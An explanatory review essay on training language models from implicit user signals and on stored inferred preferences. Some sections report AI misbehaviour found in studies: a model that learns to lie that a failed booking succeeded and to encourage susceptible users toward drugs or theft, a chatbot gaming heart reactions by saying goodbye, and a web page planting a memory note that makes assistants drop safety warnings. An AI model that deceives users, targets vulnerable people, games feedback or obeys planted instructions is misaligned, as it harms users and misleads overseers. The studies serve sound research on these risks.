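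Leaving a draft alone is weaker evidence of what someone prefers than editing it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked people to edit a paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. The paragraphs may have been good, or people may not have bothered to change them. Gröner and Chiou faced the same ambiguity when 16 participants made no changes to their first summary. They took this as a sign that the participants weren't trying and excluded them, but a system in use would probably have recorded them as satisfied.

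### Undone code

Programmers undo much of what AI tools write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions with AI coding agents, from developers who had agreed to share their logs. Only 59.4% of the code the agents produced survived into the versions developers saved to their projects. The developers discarded about 30%, and the agents themselves overwrote most of the other code that didn't survive.

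The survival rate was higher, at 65.0%, when the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues note that this could be because the code was better or because developers checked it less. Cursor's measure of how often edits persist doesn't separate these two explanations either.

The four causes apply here too, but the engineer has more evidence. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to separate "expert nitpickers", who keep the same goal and correct the agent's work, from "mind changers", who redirect it partway through. Code that a mind changer discards may be exactly what they first asked for. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others, so changes of goal probably explain only a small part of the discarded code. Unlike people who delete unsent questions, developers also often say what is wrong.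 In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages.

Bad timing can also lead a programmer to reject a good suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions had usually come after a longer gap from the previous suggestion, perhaps because they interrupted less. A model that learned only from the content of rejected suggestions would treat rejections caused by bad timing as evidence of bad code.

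Sometimes the user's edit is wrong. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks in which a user's edit conflicted with what the task required. Among the runs that failed even though the agent had solved the same task without the edit, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting behaviour still in the code. An engineer can run the tests before treating such an edit as a correction. A CV summary has no such tests, so the person's own edit is usually the best evidence available.

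## Whether unexpressed signals improve the training of language models

A developer might get a better model by learning from millions of pauses and rephrased questions, even if nobody can tell why a particular user paused or rephrased, because random errors in interpreting them partly cancel. If models trained on unexpressed signals turn out better than models trained on ratings, researchers who treat all behaviour as evidence have a strong practical argument. If the gains are small, or come from some other part of the training, developers lose little by relying on what people choose to tell them.

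### How few people rate answers

Developers want these signals mainly because few users rate answers, but the usual figure of 1–3% has a weak source. Chang and colleagues took it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2024 blog post on Nebuly's website. Nebuly sells tools for analysing user feedback, so it has an interest in making ratings look scarce. By February 2025, AI Accelerator Institute's notice for a Nebuly talk, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), put the figure at less than 1%.

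Better evidence comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations, which is close to the usual figure. These percentages don't measure the share of developers who gave ratings. The 120 or so rated conversations could have come from as many as 120 people, nearly a third of the sample.

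The ratings people do give are also unrepresentative. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found that ratings clustered at 1 and 5 out of 5 in 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that thumbs ratings of the assistant Claude may likewise over-represent very good and very bad conversations. A developer who uses only ratings therefore learns little about ordinary conversations.

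### Mouse and gaze data

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test of by-products. They recorded 59 workers, who each picked a Wikipedia topic, asked at least three questions about it, and spent at least 90 seconds doing so. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 tasks. In 695 of them, the website showed answers from two models side by side, and the worker had to say which was better before asking anything else.

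The researchers' classifier predicted these choices from measurements such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. It was right 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for reward models that saw only the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no training on the workers' choices and scored 53% when asked to pick the better answer, while guessing would give 50%. The text probably predicted the choices poorly because the answers came from capable models and rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice.

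The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the classifier on. Accuracy was 61% with every measurement left in. The method did much worse at predicting how a worker would score a single answer, explaining only about 5% of the variation in scores. This is a serious weakness because an ordinary chat shows one answer at a time.

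Better predictions help a developer only if they lead to better models. Chang and colleagues trained eight small models, with roughly one to four billion parameters each, to imitate the answers in the dataset. They then used DPO to make each model favour the predicted winners. GPT-4.1 mini judged the models' answers to 300 prompts before and after DPO, giving each answer a score out of 10.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score after DPO |
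|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' stated preferences | (the standard) | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse data's lead is unlikely to be due to which prompts the judge happened to see. But it is strange that labels differing from the workers' choices more than a third of the time produced better models than the choices themselves did.

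Part of the gap between 0.35 and 0.11 arose because the two kinds of label went through different training. The classifier attaches a confidence to each prediction, and the researchers used a variant of DPO that relies more on confident ones. The workers' choices had no confidence attached, so the researchers used ordinary DPO. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor result for stated preferences to this difference. The gap therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than what people say. A fairer test would have asked workers how sure they were and used their answers as the confidence. The comparison between mouse and text, 0.35 against 0.12, is sounder because both used the same variant.

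Mouse data probably helped because people tend to scroll to the end of a long answer they like. The gain was 0.22 on short answers and 0.43 on long ones. Gaze estimates from a webcam are noisier, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the classifier using both signals learned some of the noise. The improvement from mouse data doesn't seem to come from padding, since the models trained on it wrote answers about 11% shorter than before. Two of the eight models gained more from the text-based labels than from mouse data.

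Using a language model as judge is harder to excuse. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 could barely predict which answers these workers preferred, a higher score from GPT-4.1 mini is weak evidence that the workers would prefer the new answers. The differences GPT-4.1 mini had to judge may have been easier to see, though, because small models make more obvious mistakes. Chang and colleagues also ran a check with people, but only on 30 prompts and one of the eight models. Workers' overall scores rose by 0.38 after training on mouse and gaze data together. After training on text-based labels, they fell by 0.05 according to one of the paper's tables and by 0.41 according to another. The check left out the mouse-only version, which had done best.

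This method is also harder to scale than an ordinary reward model, which can score thousands of new answers during training without anyone reading them. The mouse classifier can't score an answer until a person has read it while being recorded, so each new round of training needs more recorded users. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also worry that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent.

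### Complaints, praise and rephrased questions

Follow-up messages are easier to collect, because users have already sent them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model could pick out feedback in chat logs, and trained models to favour answers that drew praise over those that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues built on this work and found that such training can make models worse.

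The researchers began by labelling every follow-up message in about 110 conversations. Some came from LMSYS, where people were mostly testing models against each other, and the rest from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS, in 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in almost all messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative.

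These rates are high partly because Liu and colleagues count a rephrased question as feedback. Nam and colleagues counted only turns where a developer's wording sounded pleased or annoyed, and found that about 8% of turns did. That is still 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating.

Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. When GPT-4o mini labelled every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A training set of thousands of conversations labelled this way contains many mistakes.

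Praise has a worse problem than scarcity. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, on average, than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read the conversations, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some were trying to talk it out of its safety rules, and praised it to keep it going. The praise was sincere evidence of what those users wanted, so better detection wouldn't help. A developer would have to decide that some satisfied users shouldn't count. (Models can also learn to manipulate users into giving good feedback, which is a separate danger.)

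Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests from the logs, and trained two older, weaker models to imitate them. In one version GPT-4o mini saw only the original request, and in another it also saw the user's complaint. These are the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat logs:

| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (complex requests) |
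|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour praised answers over criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Imitate new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Imitate new answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Imitate new answers that respond to the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on short questions and the worst on complex ones. The third row is a control that shows how much the model gained simply by imitating a stronger one. On WildBench, this imitation accounts for all of the improvement. The numbers differ for the other model and the other set of logs, but on WildBench, answers to random requests always beat answers that took the complaint into account.

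Liu and colleagues suggest that the short questions leave the model more to guess, whereas users spell out what they want in WildBench requests. A model trained on complaints may learn to look for unspoken wishes when it should follow the instructions. If they are right, the model makes the same mistake as an assistant that offers career advice to someone who asked for help with a CV.

A newer method gets more out of the same kind of data. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither a stronger model nor labels for good and bad feedback. They give a model the user's next message in advance and compute how likely it would then have been to write each word of its original answer. Training makes words that become more likely in hindsight more likely in future, and the rest less so. The signal for each word is

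log (probability given the follow-up / probability without it).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model originally gave the second word of its answer a probability of 0.5, but with the complaint in its context, it gives that word 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training makes the word less likely. A follow-up that changes the subject should leave the probabilities nearly unchanged, so the model learns little from it. This method avoids having to decide which messages are feedback, but it works only as well as the model understands the complaint.

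Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models, each with four to eight billion parameters, on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers, the smallest model's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, while the other three gained between 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points. All four improved by 0.2 to 1.3 points at following precise instructions. The smallest model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Most of the gains are modest, but they show that raw follow-up messages can help if the training method suits them.

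### Learning from dissatisfaction

Wang, Li and colleagues designed DRIFT to learn from complaints alone, because users complain more often than they praise. Their data come from WildFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 labelled WildChat conversations by whether the user seemed satisfied. Users seemed dissatisfied in about 12% of the conversations and satisfied in 5%.

DRIFT turns each complaint into a comparison. It treats the answer that drew the complaint as worse than a new answer, which the model in training writes after seeing the complaint and an instruction to do better. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new preferred answers and the process repeats. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that this keeps giving the model something to learn from if a reasonable share of the new answers really are better than the old ones.

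After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.3. Both models' win rates on AlpacaEval rose by about 9 percentage points. But the gains were only 3.0 and 1.4 points on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

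It isn't clear how much the users' dissatisfaction contributed to the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues also ran DRIFT on a dataset with no real users, in which GPT-4 scored the answers. The gains on WildBench were 1.7 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, compared with 3.0 and 3.2 from real complaints. The wording of the complaints seems to have mattered little, because hiding it from the model when it wrote the new answers made only a small difference. The losing answers in WildFeedback came from older GPT models, so DRIFT may partly teach a model to prefer its own answers to those of older models. A run using random answers from the logs as the losing answers, like Liu and colleagues' control, would help settle this.

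Some users complain when a model refuses a harmful request, so learning from complaints could make models less safe. Wang, Li and colleagues checked for this with standard tests of harmful compliance and toxic language, and found no increase in either.

### Answers that get no response

Most answers get neither praise nor complaint. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn from these answers too, using a method called ImplicitRM. They take copying as their main example. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in the habit of acting on answers like that one, which they write as

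Y = Y* × T,

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if they would act on liking it, and Y is 1 if they copy it. When nobody copies an answer, there are three possibilities. The user liked it but had no reason to copy it, disliked it and would have copied a better one, or disliked it and wouldn't have copied anything.

The chance that a user liked an answer they didn't copy depends on how often people copy good answers of that kind. Suppose the model starts with a 70% belief that an answer is good. If users copy 80% of good factual answers, then the belief after no copy is

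0.7 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.44, or about 32%.

In casual conversation, where users might copy only 5% of good answers, the absence of a copy barely lowers the probability that an answer was good, from 70% to 69%. For every answer, ImplicitRM estimates how likely it is to be good and how likely a user would be to copy it if it were, then uses the resulting probabilities as labels. A naive reward model would count every uncopied answer as disliked.

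On three datasets, ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in people's true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for the naive approach. Two language models trained with its scores also did better on safety tests than models trained with the naive scores. But Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated the silence by taking datasets in which every answer already had a label and hiding many of the labels according to a rule. Real users may stay silent for reasons that no such rule includes, such as wanting to keep the conversation out of a company's training data.

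The theory also has a gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the three possibilities are correct, but a record of copying shows only the probability that a user likes an answer multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it copies it. A 20% copying rate could mean that 40% of users like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it. Xing found the same kind of ambiguity in ordinary comparisons. More data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity, so the method must rely on assumptions about which answers people tend to copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested no rate of acting below 10% of satisfied users, which is well above the share who seem to press thumbs-up.

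### What researchers check the signals against

These studies all test whether a signal reflects preferences by comparing it with stated preferences. Chang and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the workers' choices. For WildFeedback, GPT-4 learned to recognise dissatisfaction from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues checked their measure of developers' wording against thumbs ratings, though only 32 turns had both a rating and wording that wasn't neutral.

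Checking an easily collected signal against people's stated choices is a sensible way to calibrate it, but it can't show that the signal reveals something those choices leave out. Suppose a worker lingers over a chatty answer, then chooses a drier one because it seems more respectable. A classifier that predicts the chatty answer is marked wrong, even if the worker enjoyed that answer more. Some of the 36% of cases that Chang and colleagues' classifier got wrong may be like this and others may be real errors, but their test can't distinguish between them.

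Researchers would need a third measure to judge between the signal and the statement. They could look at what people do later. Nam and colleagues found that developers who sounded happier with the assistant in one four-week period were more likely to use it in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. Researchers could also ask people again when they know more. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, point out that feedback during or just after a chat captures a single moment, and propose asking a second question when the software detects a later event that may be related. The person with the CV could say after an interview whether the advice had been any good. Behavioural economists would probably trust that answer more than the first, but it is still something the person chooses to tell the system.

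For withheld signals, even the ordinary check is missing, because nobody rates a reply to a question they deleted.

### People who refuse to be recorded

Calibration also works only if the signal means the same thing in the people it is later used on. The workers in the IFLLM dataset had agreed to be recorded, and they read to compare answers because they had to judge each one. Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. Chang and colleagues propose using mouse data from ordinary users, who read to get something done and usually don't rate answers.

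People who accept this kind of recording are a self-selected group. Henninger, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Attitudes toward Mouse-Tracking Paradata Collection*, asked 1,498 people in Germany whether they would take part in a hypothetical paid survey. Of those asked, 86% were willing when the description didn't mention mouse tracking, compared with 75% when it did. When people could decide about the tracking separately, only 62% accepted both the survey and the tracking. Explaining why researchers wanted the data did not raise these figures.

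Webcam studies lose even more people. Chen-Sankey, Elhabashy and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Visual Attention to Tobacco Marketing Materials Among Young Adult Smokers*, invited 2,023 young American smokers to do a short eye-tracking task. Most of them started it, but only 38% finished and only 19% produced usable data. Some were lost because of unsuitable equipment or poor lighting rather than refusal. But the losses weren't random, since Black participants were less likely to finish than white participants.

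Chat logs have a similar bias. A user who leaves for good after one bad answer sends no follow-up message. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop the 6,000 or so that contained only one exchange.

An invented example shows how badly this could mislead a developer. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, and half of them like it. One hundred have agreed to be recorded and to give ratings. In this group, 70% of those who like the answer linger over it, compared with 30% of those who don't like it. The other 900 are in more of a hurry and linger mainly when an answer confuses them, so 40% of those who like it linger, compared with 60% of those who don't like it.

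| Group | Linger and like it | Linger and dislike it | Share of lingerers who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to recording and ratings (100) | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Everyone else (900) | 180 | 270 | 40% |
| Total | 215 | 285 | 43% |

The developer sees only the first row and concludes that lingering is a good sign. That rule is wrong 57% of the time when applied to everyone, and a reward model trained on it would learn to favour confusing answers. Recruiting another thousand volunteers would make the developer more confident in the 70% figure, but the figure would be no more accurate for everyone else.

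The real difference between the groups may be much smaller than this, or may not exist, but the developer can't tell which from volunteers' data. Even if software could count the 450 people who linger among the other 900, the developer still wouldn't know whether they liked the answer. The overall share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of them did, to 97%, if all of them did.

A developer could narrow that range by asking a random sample of users a single question and working hard to get a reply from each. This would bring in many people who never think of rating, but not those who object to being observed, such as the 28% of willing survey-takers in Henninger and colleagues' study who declined mouse tracking when given a separate choice about it. Nobody knows whether the signal works for these people, and they have already said they don't want it collected.

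## What happens when systems optimise for these signals or store what they infer

A signal that means the same thing for every user can still become unreliable once a developer trains a model to elicit it. Suppose people linger over a reply either because it is good or because it is confusing. Among ordinary replies, quality varies a lot and confusion only a little, so lingering is a fairly good sign of quality. But a model rewarded when people linger can earn that reward by writing either better replies or more confusing ones. If confusing replies are easier to write, people will linger over replies that are no better than before.

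Suppose the lingering score is quality plus confusion, which are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2 points for quality and 1 for confusion. Quality then accounts for 2²/(2² + 1²) = 80% of the variation in the score, so if a reply scores 5 points above average, 4 of those points come from quality on average. The score therefore works well for choosing between existing replies. But the 80% applies only to those replies, and a model in training writes new ones. If it learns to add 5 points of confusion, it gets the same score with no gain in quality.

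### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on Love Reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would, and at first it did very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when each version went live.

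The researchers then used the reward model in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each resulting version on users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

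The retrained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. This is because people often give one as they end a conversation, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't make the conversation better.

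The 28% increase in hearts was real, but it amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts as a signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. The live test measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether people came back more to a chatbot that often said goodbye.

Hearts are expressed preferences, since a user has to press on a message and pick the emoji, though Han and colleagues call them an implicit signal. Training can therefore spoil expressed signals as well as silent ones. Silent signals have an extra disadvantage, because a user who is tired of the goodbyes can stop giving hearts but can't easily stop pausing.

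### What Twitter users said they wanted

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

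The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
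| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be angrier than a random one from the newest-first ranking about 63% of the time. Participants would prefer to see the engagement-ranked tweet slightly more often than not, about 52% of the time, but only about 45% of the time if both tweets were political.

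Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which an impulsive self can raise engagement without making the user better off. An economist who counts only choices could reply that people enjoy political arguments more than they admit. The ratings can't rule that out, and participants said tweets from the engagement ranking made them feel a little happier as well as angrier. But if people enjoy these arguments, their answers are misleading about politics in particular, since they rated the ranking as a whole slightly favourably.

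The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Milli and colleagues also measured reactions to single tweets. They point out that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each participant's tweets, about twenty in all, by stated preference (whether the person wanted to see more like them) and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before.

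People may well have wanted a feed with fewer opponents in it, so this side effect doesn't show that their answers misrepresented what they wanted. The worry is about what such feeds do to politics. The evidence is also preliminary. Milli and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the twenty tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking, may have included few civil ones from opponents. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack opponents, hostile content fell sharply without people seeing more from their own side.

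### Learning which users to manipulate

Twitter's ranking algorithm could only select from tweets that people had already written. A chat assistant writes its own replies, so it can also learn to influence the person giving the feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the tests. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when told about the error, but they couldn't see whether the booking had gone through, so the model learned to lie that it had. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and gave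 good feedback when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

Few real users would reward that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users responding this way. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. If, for example, honest advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement earns it from 10% and 90%, a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by encouraging only the susceptible users, however few they are.

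- Honest advice for everyone earns a thumbs-up 79.0% of the time.
- Encouragement for everyone earns it 11.6% of the time.
- Encouragement for susceptible users only earns it 80.2% of the time.

A developer who monitored the average would see approval rise by about one percentage point and probably take it for an improvement.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

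These results come from simulations with users designed to reward bad behaviour. They show that a model can learn to identify such users if they exist, but we don't know how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. It can learn tricks that work on the average rater, but not ones tailored to individual raters. A user's conversation reveals much more, and stored inferences about the user would presumably make targeting even easier.

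### Users who perform for the algorithm

Users also adapt to the system. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to find out how much. The 657 people in their analysis each listened to songs for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, some read that the software would focus on their likes and dislikes, and others that it would focus on how long they listened. In fact, the player picked songs at random throughout.

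People who thought likes and dislikes mattered pressed those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations spent roughly 18% less time on each song than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the software more to learn from. Because the songs were random, both groups probably liked them equally. A system that treated listening time as enjoyment would have wrongly inferred that the people who expected recommendations liked the music less.

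There is weaker evidence that people changed their listening time to show what they thought of particular songs. Those who read that listening time counted varied it more from song to song, as they would if they listened longer to songs they wanted more of. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

When Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, about 47% described doing so. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely across ten runs. But some answers were clear. One person ignored songs they liked to keep similar artists from filling their feed, and another let videos they disliked keep playing and walked out of the room.

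Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media apps for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) and found that they often changed their behaviour to shape their feeds, which the researchers called "intentional implicit feedback". People did this especially to get more varied content, for instance by quickly skipping videos of a kind they normally enjoy. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had engaged with or avoided content to influence what others would see.

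Developers value pauses and listening times partly because people don't normally control them. Once users know that a system learns from these signals, some will use them to send it deliberate messages, and developers can't tell from a log which signals were deliberate. Asking permission, which privacy theorists want, can therefore change the evidence being collected. A company could avoid this by keeping the recording secret, but then users couldn't consent to it.

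The change isn't always for the worse. If a person skips a cat video they would have enjoyed because they want to see fewer of them, an app that then shows fewer is doing what they want. But if the app also records that they dislike cats, it may be wrong. They may only have wanted a break, and next month they may want cat videos that the app no longer shows them.

Temporary behaviour can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended.

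### What a stored preference leaves out

Chat assistants with a memory face the same risk, because they save notes about a user and apply them to later questions. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how these notes affect answers about 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer must warn that running it in the garage could fill the house with carbon monoxide. Each decision had two or three such critical points, and an answer counted as incomplete only if two other models both marked it as missing at least one.

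Cahyono varied only what the assistant remembered. In one version, its memory recorded that the user prefers short, simple answers. In another, the user had asked for help with something unrelated, such as organising a garage, and mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The assistant then wrote its own notes, which nearly always recorded the remark as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", and added an instruction to use reassuring language. In a third version, the user had asked for a summary of a web page containing a visible line that told AI assistants to remember that this user wants very short answers and no warnings.

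| Model | No such note | Stated preference | Note from a remark | Planted by a web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The figures are the share of answers that left out something critical. With the planted note, Gemini's entire answer about the generator was "Under an eave or awning."

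The column for notes from a remark is the most relevant to inferred preferences, but its effects are the least certain. Some of the increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the share of incomplete answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 3 or 4 for the others, and only DeepSeek's increase was clear. Inferred notes rarely led a model to make a personal choice for the user, such as which type of life insurance to buy, whereas a stated preference for short answers did so in up to 38% of cases. In this experiment, then, the models were more likely to over-apply preferences the user had stated than ones they had inferred.

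Of the answers that left out something critical after an inferred note, between 75% and 94% gave no sign of the omission. Such omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which users can check, because users have no reason to look for a warning they have never seen.

It is still unclear whether people would make worse decisions. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and generate a plan after reading each answer. Its plans were harmful or uninformed 20% of the time, both with no note and with the planted one. But Luna already has information about carbon monoxide that someone who needs to ask may lack. A language model also generated the decisions and their critical points, and the only person to review the final set was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects.

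### Preferences that don't fit the request

An assistant can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. If it had stored a guess that the person with the CV was unhappy at work, it might add some bitterness to a speech for a colleague's leaving party. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tested four open models on requests that came with several preferences, only some of them relevant. In one set of 150 requests, the models had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations, and about 80% of these preferences didn't belong in the answer.

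When the researchers asked only which preferences to use, the models correctly rejected between 66% and 75% of the irrelevant ones. When they asked for an answer, irrelevant preferences still influenced it. Another model scored this leakage from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 6.2 to 7.3 for inferred preferences and from 8.1 to 9.5 for preferences users had stated outright. Inferred preferences probably leaked less because the models missed more of them, since the models also did less to satisfy the inferred preferences that were relevant.

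To find out why models used preferences they could recognise as irrelevant, Jang and colleagues measured the log odds each model assigned to using a preference. Telling the model that it would also have to write an answer raised these log odds by 0.5 to 1.4 for inferred preferences. A rise of 1.1 would increase the chance of using a preference from 30% to 56%. The models still distinguished relevant preferences from irrelevant ones about as well, but became more likely to use both kinds.

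Average leakage fell to between 4.9 and 6.2 when the model chose the preferences in a separate step, before it was asked to write anything, but a lot still leaked. Cahyono's results also favour separating the steps. A model left out less when it first listed what the user had to know, without seeing notes about their personality, and only then wrote a simple answer.

### Apply it, show it or ask

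An assistant that has inferred something about a user can apply the inference silently, show it so that the user can correct it, or ask before relying on it.

The argument for applying an inferred preference silently is that people don't want to spell everything out. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who dislikes sharing their live location but wants to keep their family updated. A service that sends a pin on arrival respects the literal wording, but it still builds a record of where they have been, which they would probably dislike too. Training a model to infer such unstated wishes raised its score for following preferences from 23% to 85% on the researchers' own test. Ordinary training on the same data reached 83%, so most of the gain came from the examples. Because the preferences were simulated,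 the results show that a model can learn to make these inferences, but not how often it would be right about real people.

If an assistant acts on a guess without asking, the user spends no effort when the guess is right but may not find out when it is wrong, as with the missing warnings. Storing the guess makes this worse. Suppose a question takes ten seconds to answer, a wrong guess takes 30 seconds to correct, and 20% of guesses are wrong. If the assistant applies the guess to one reply, the user loses six seconds on average (0.2 × 30), which is less than answering the question would take. If the assistant stores the guess and applies it to 20 replies, and the user corrects each bad reply without tracing the problem to the stored guess, the average loss is two minutes, while answering the question still takes ten seconds. Waiting for the user to notice is acceptable when the wrong guess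 is about formatting, but not when it is that the user doesn't want safety warnings.

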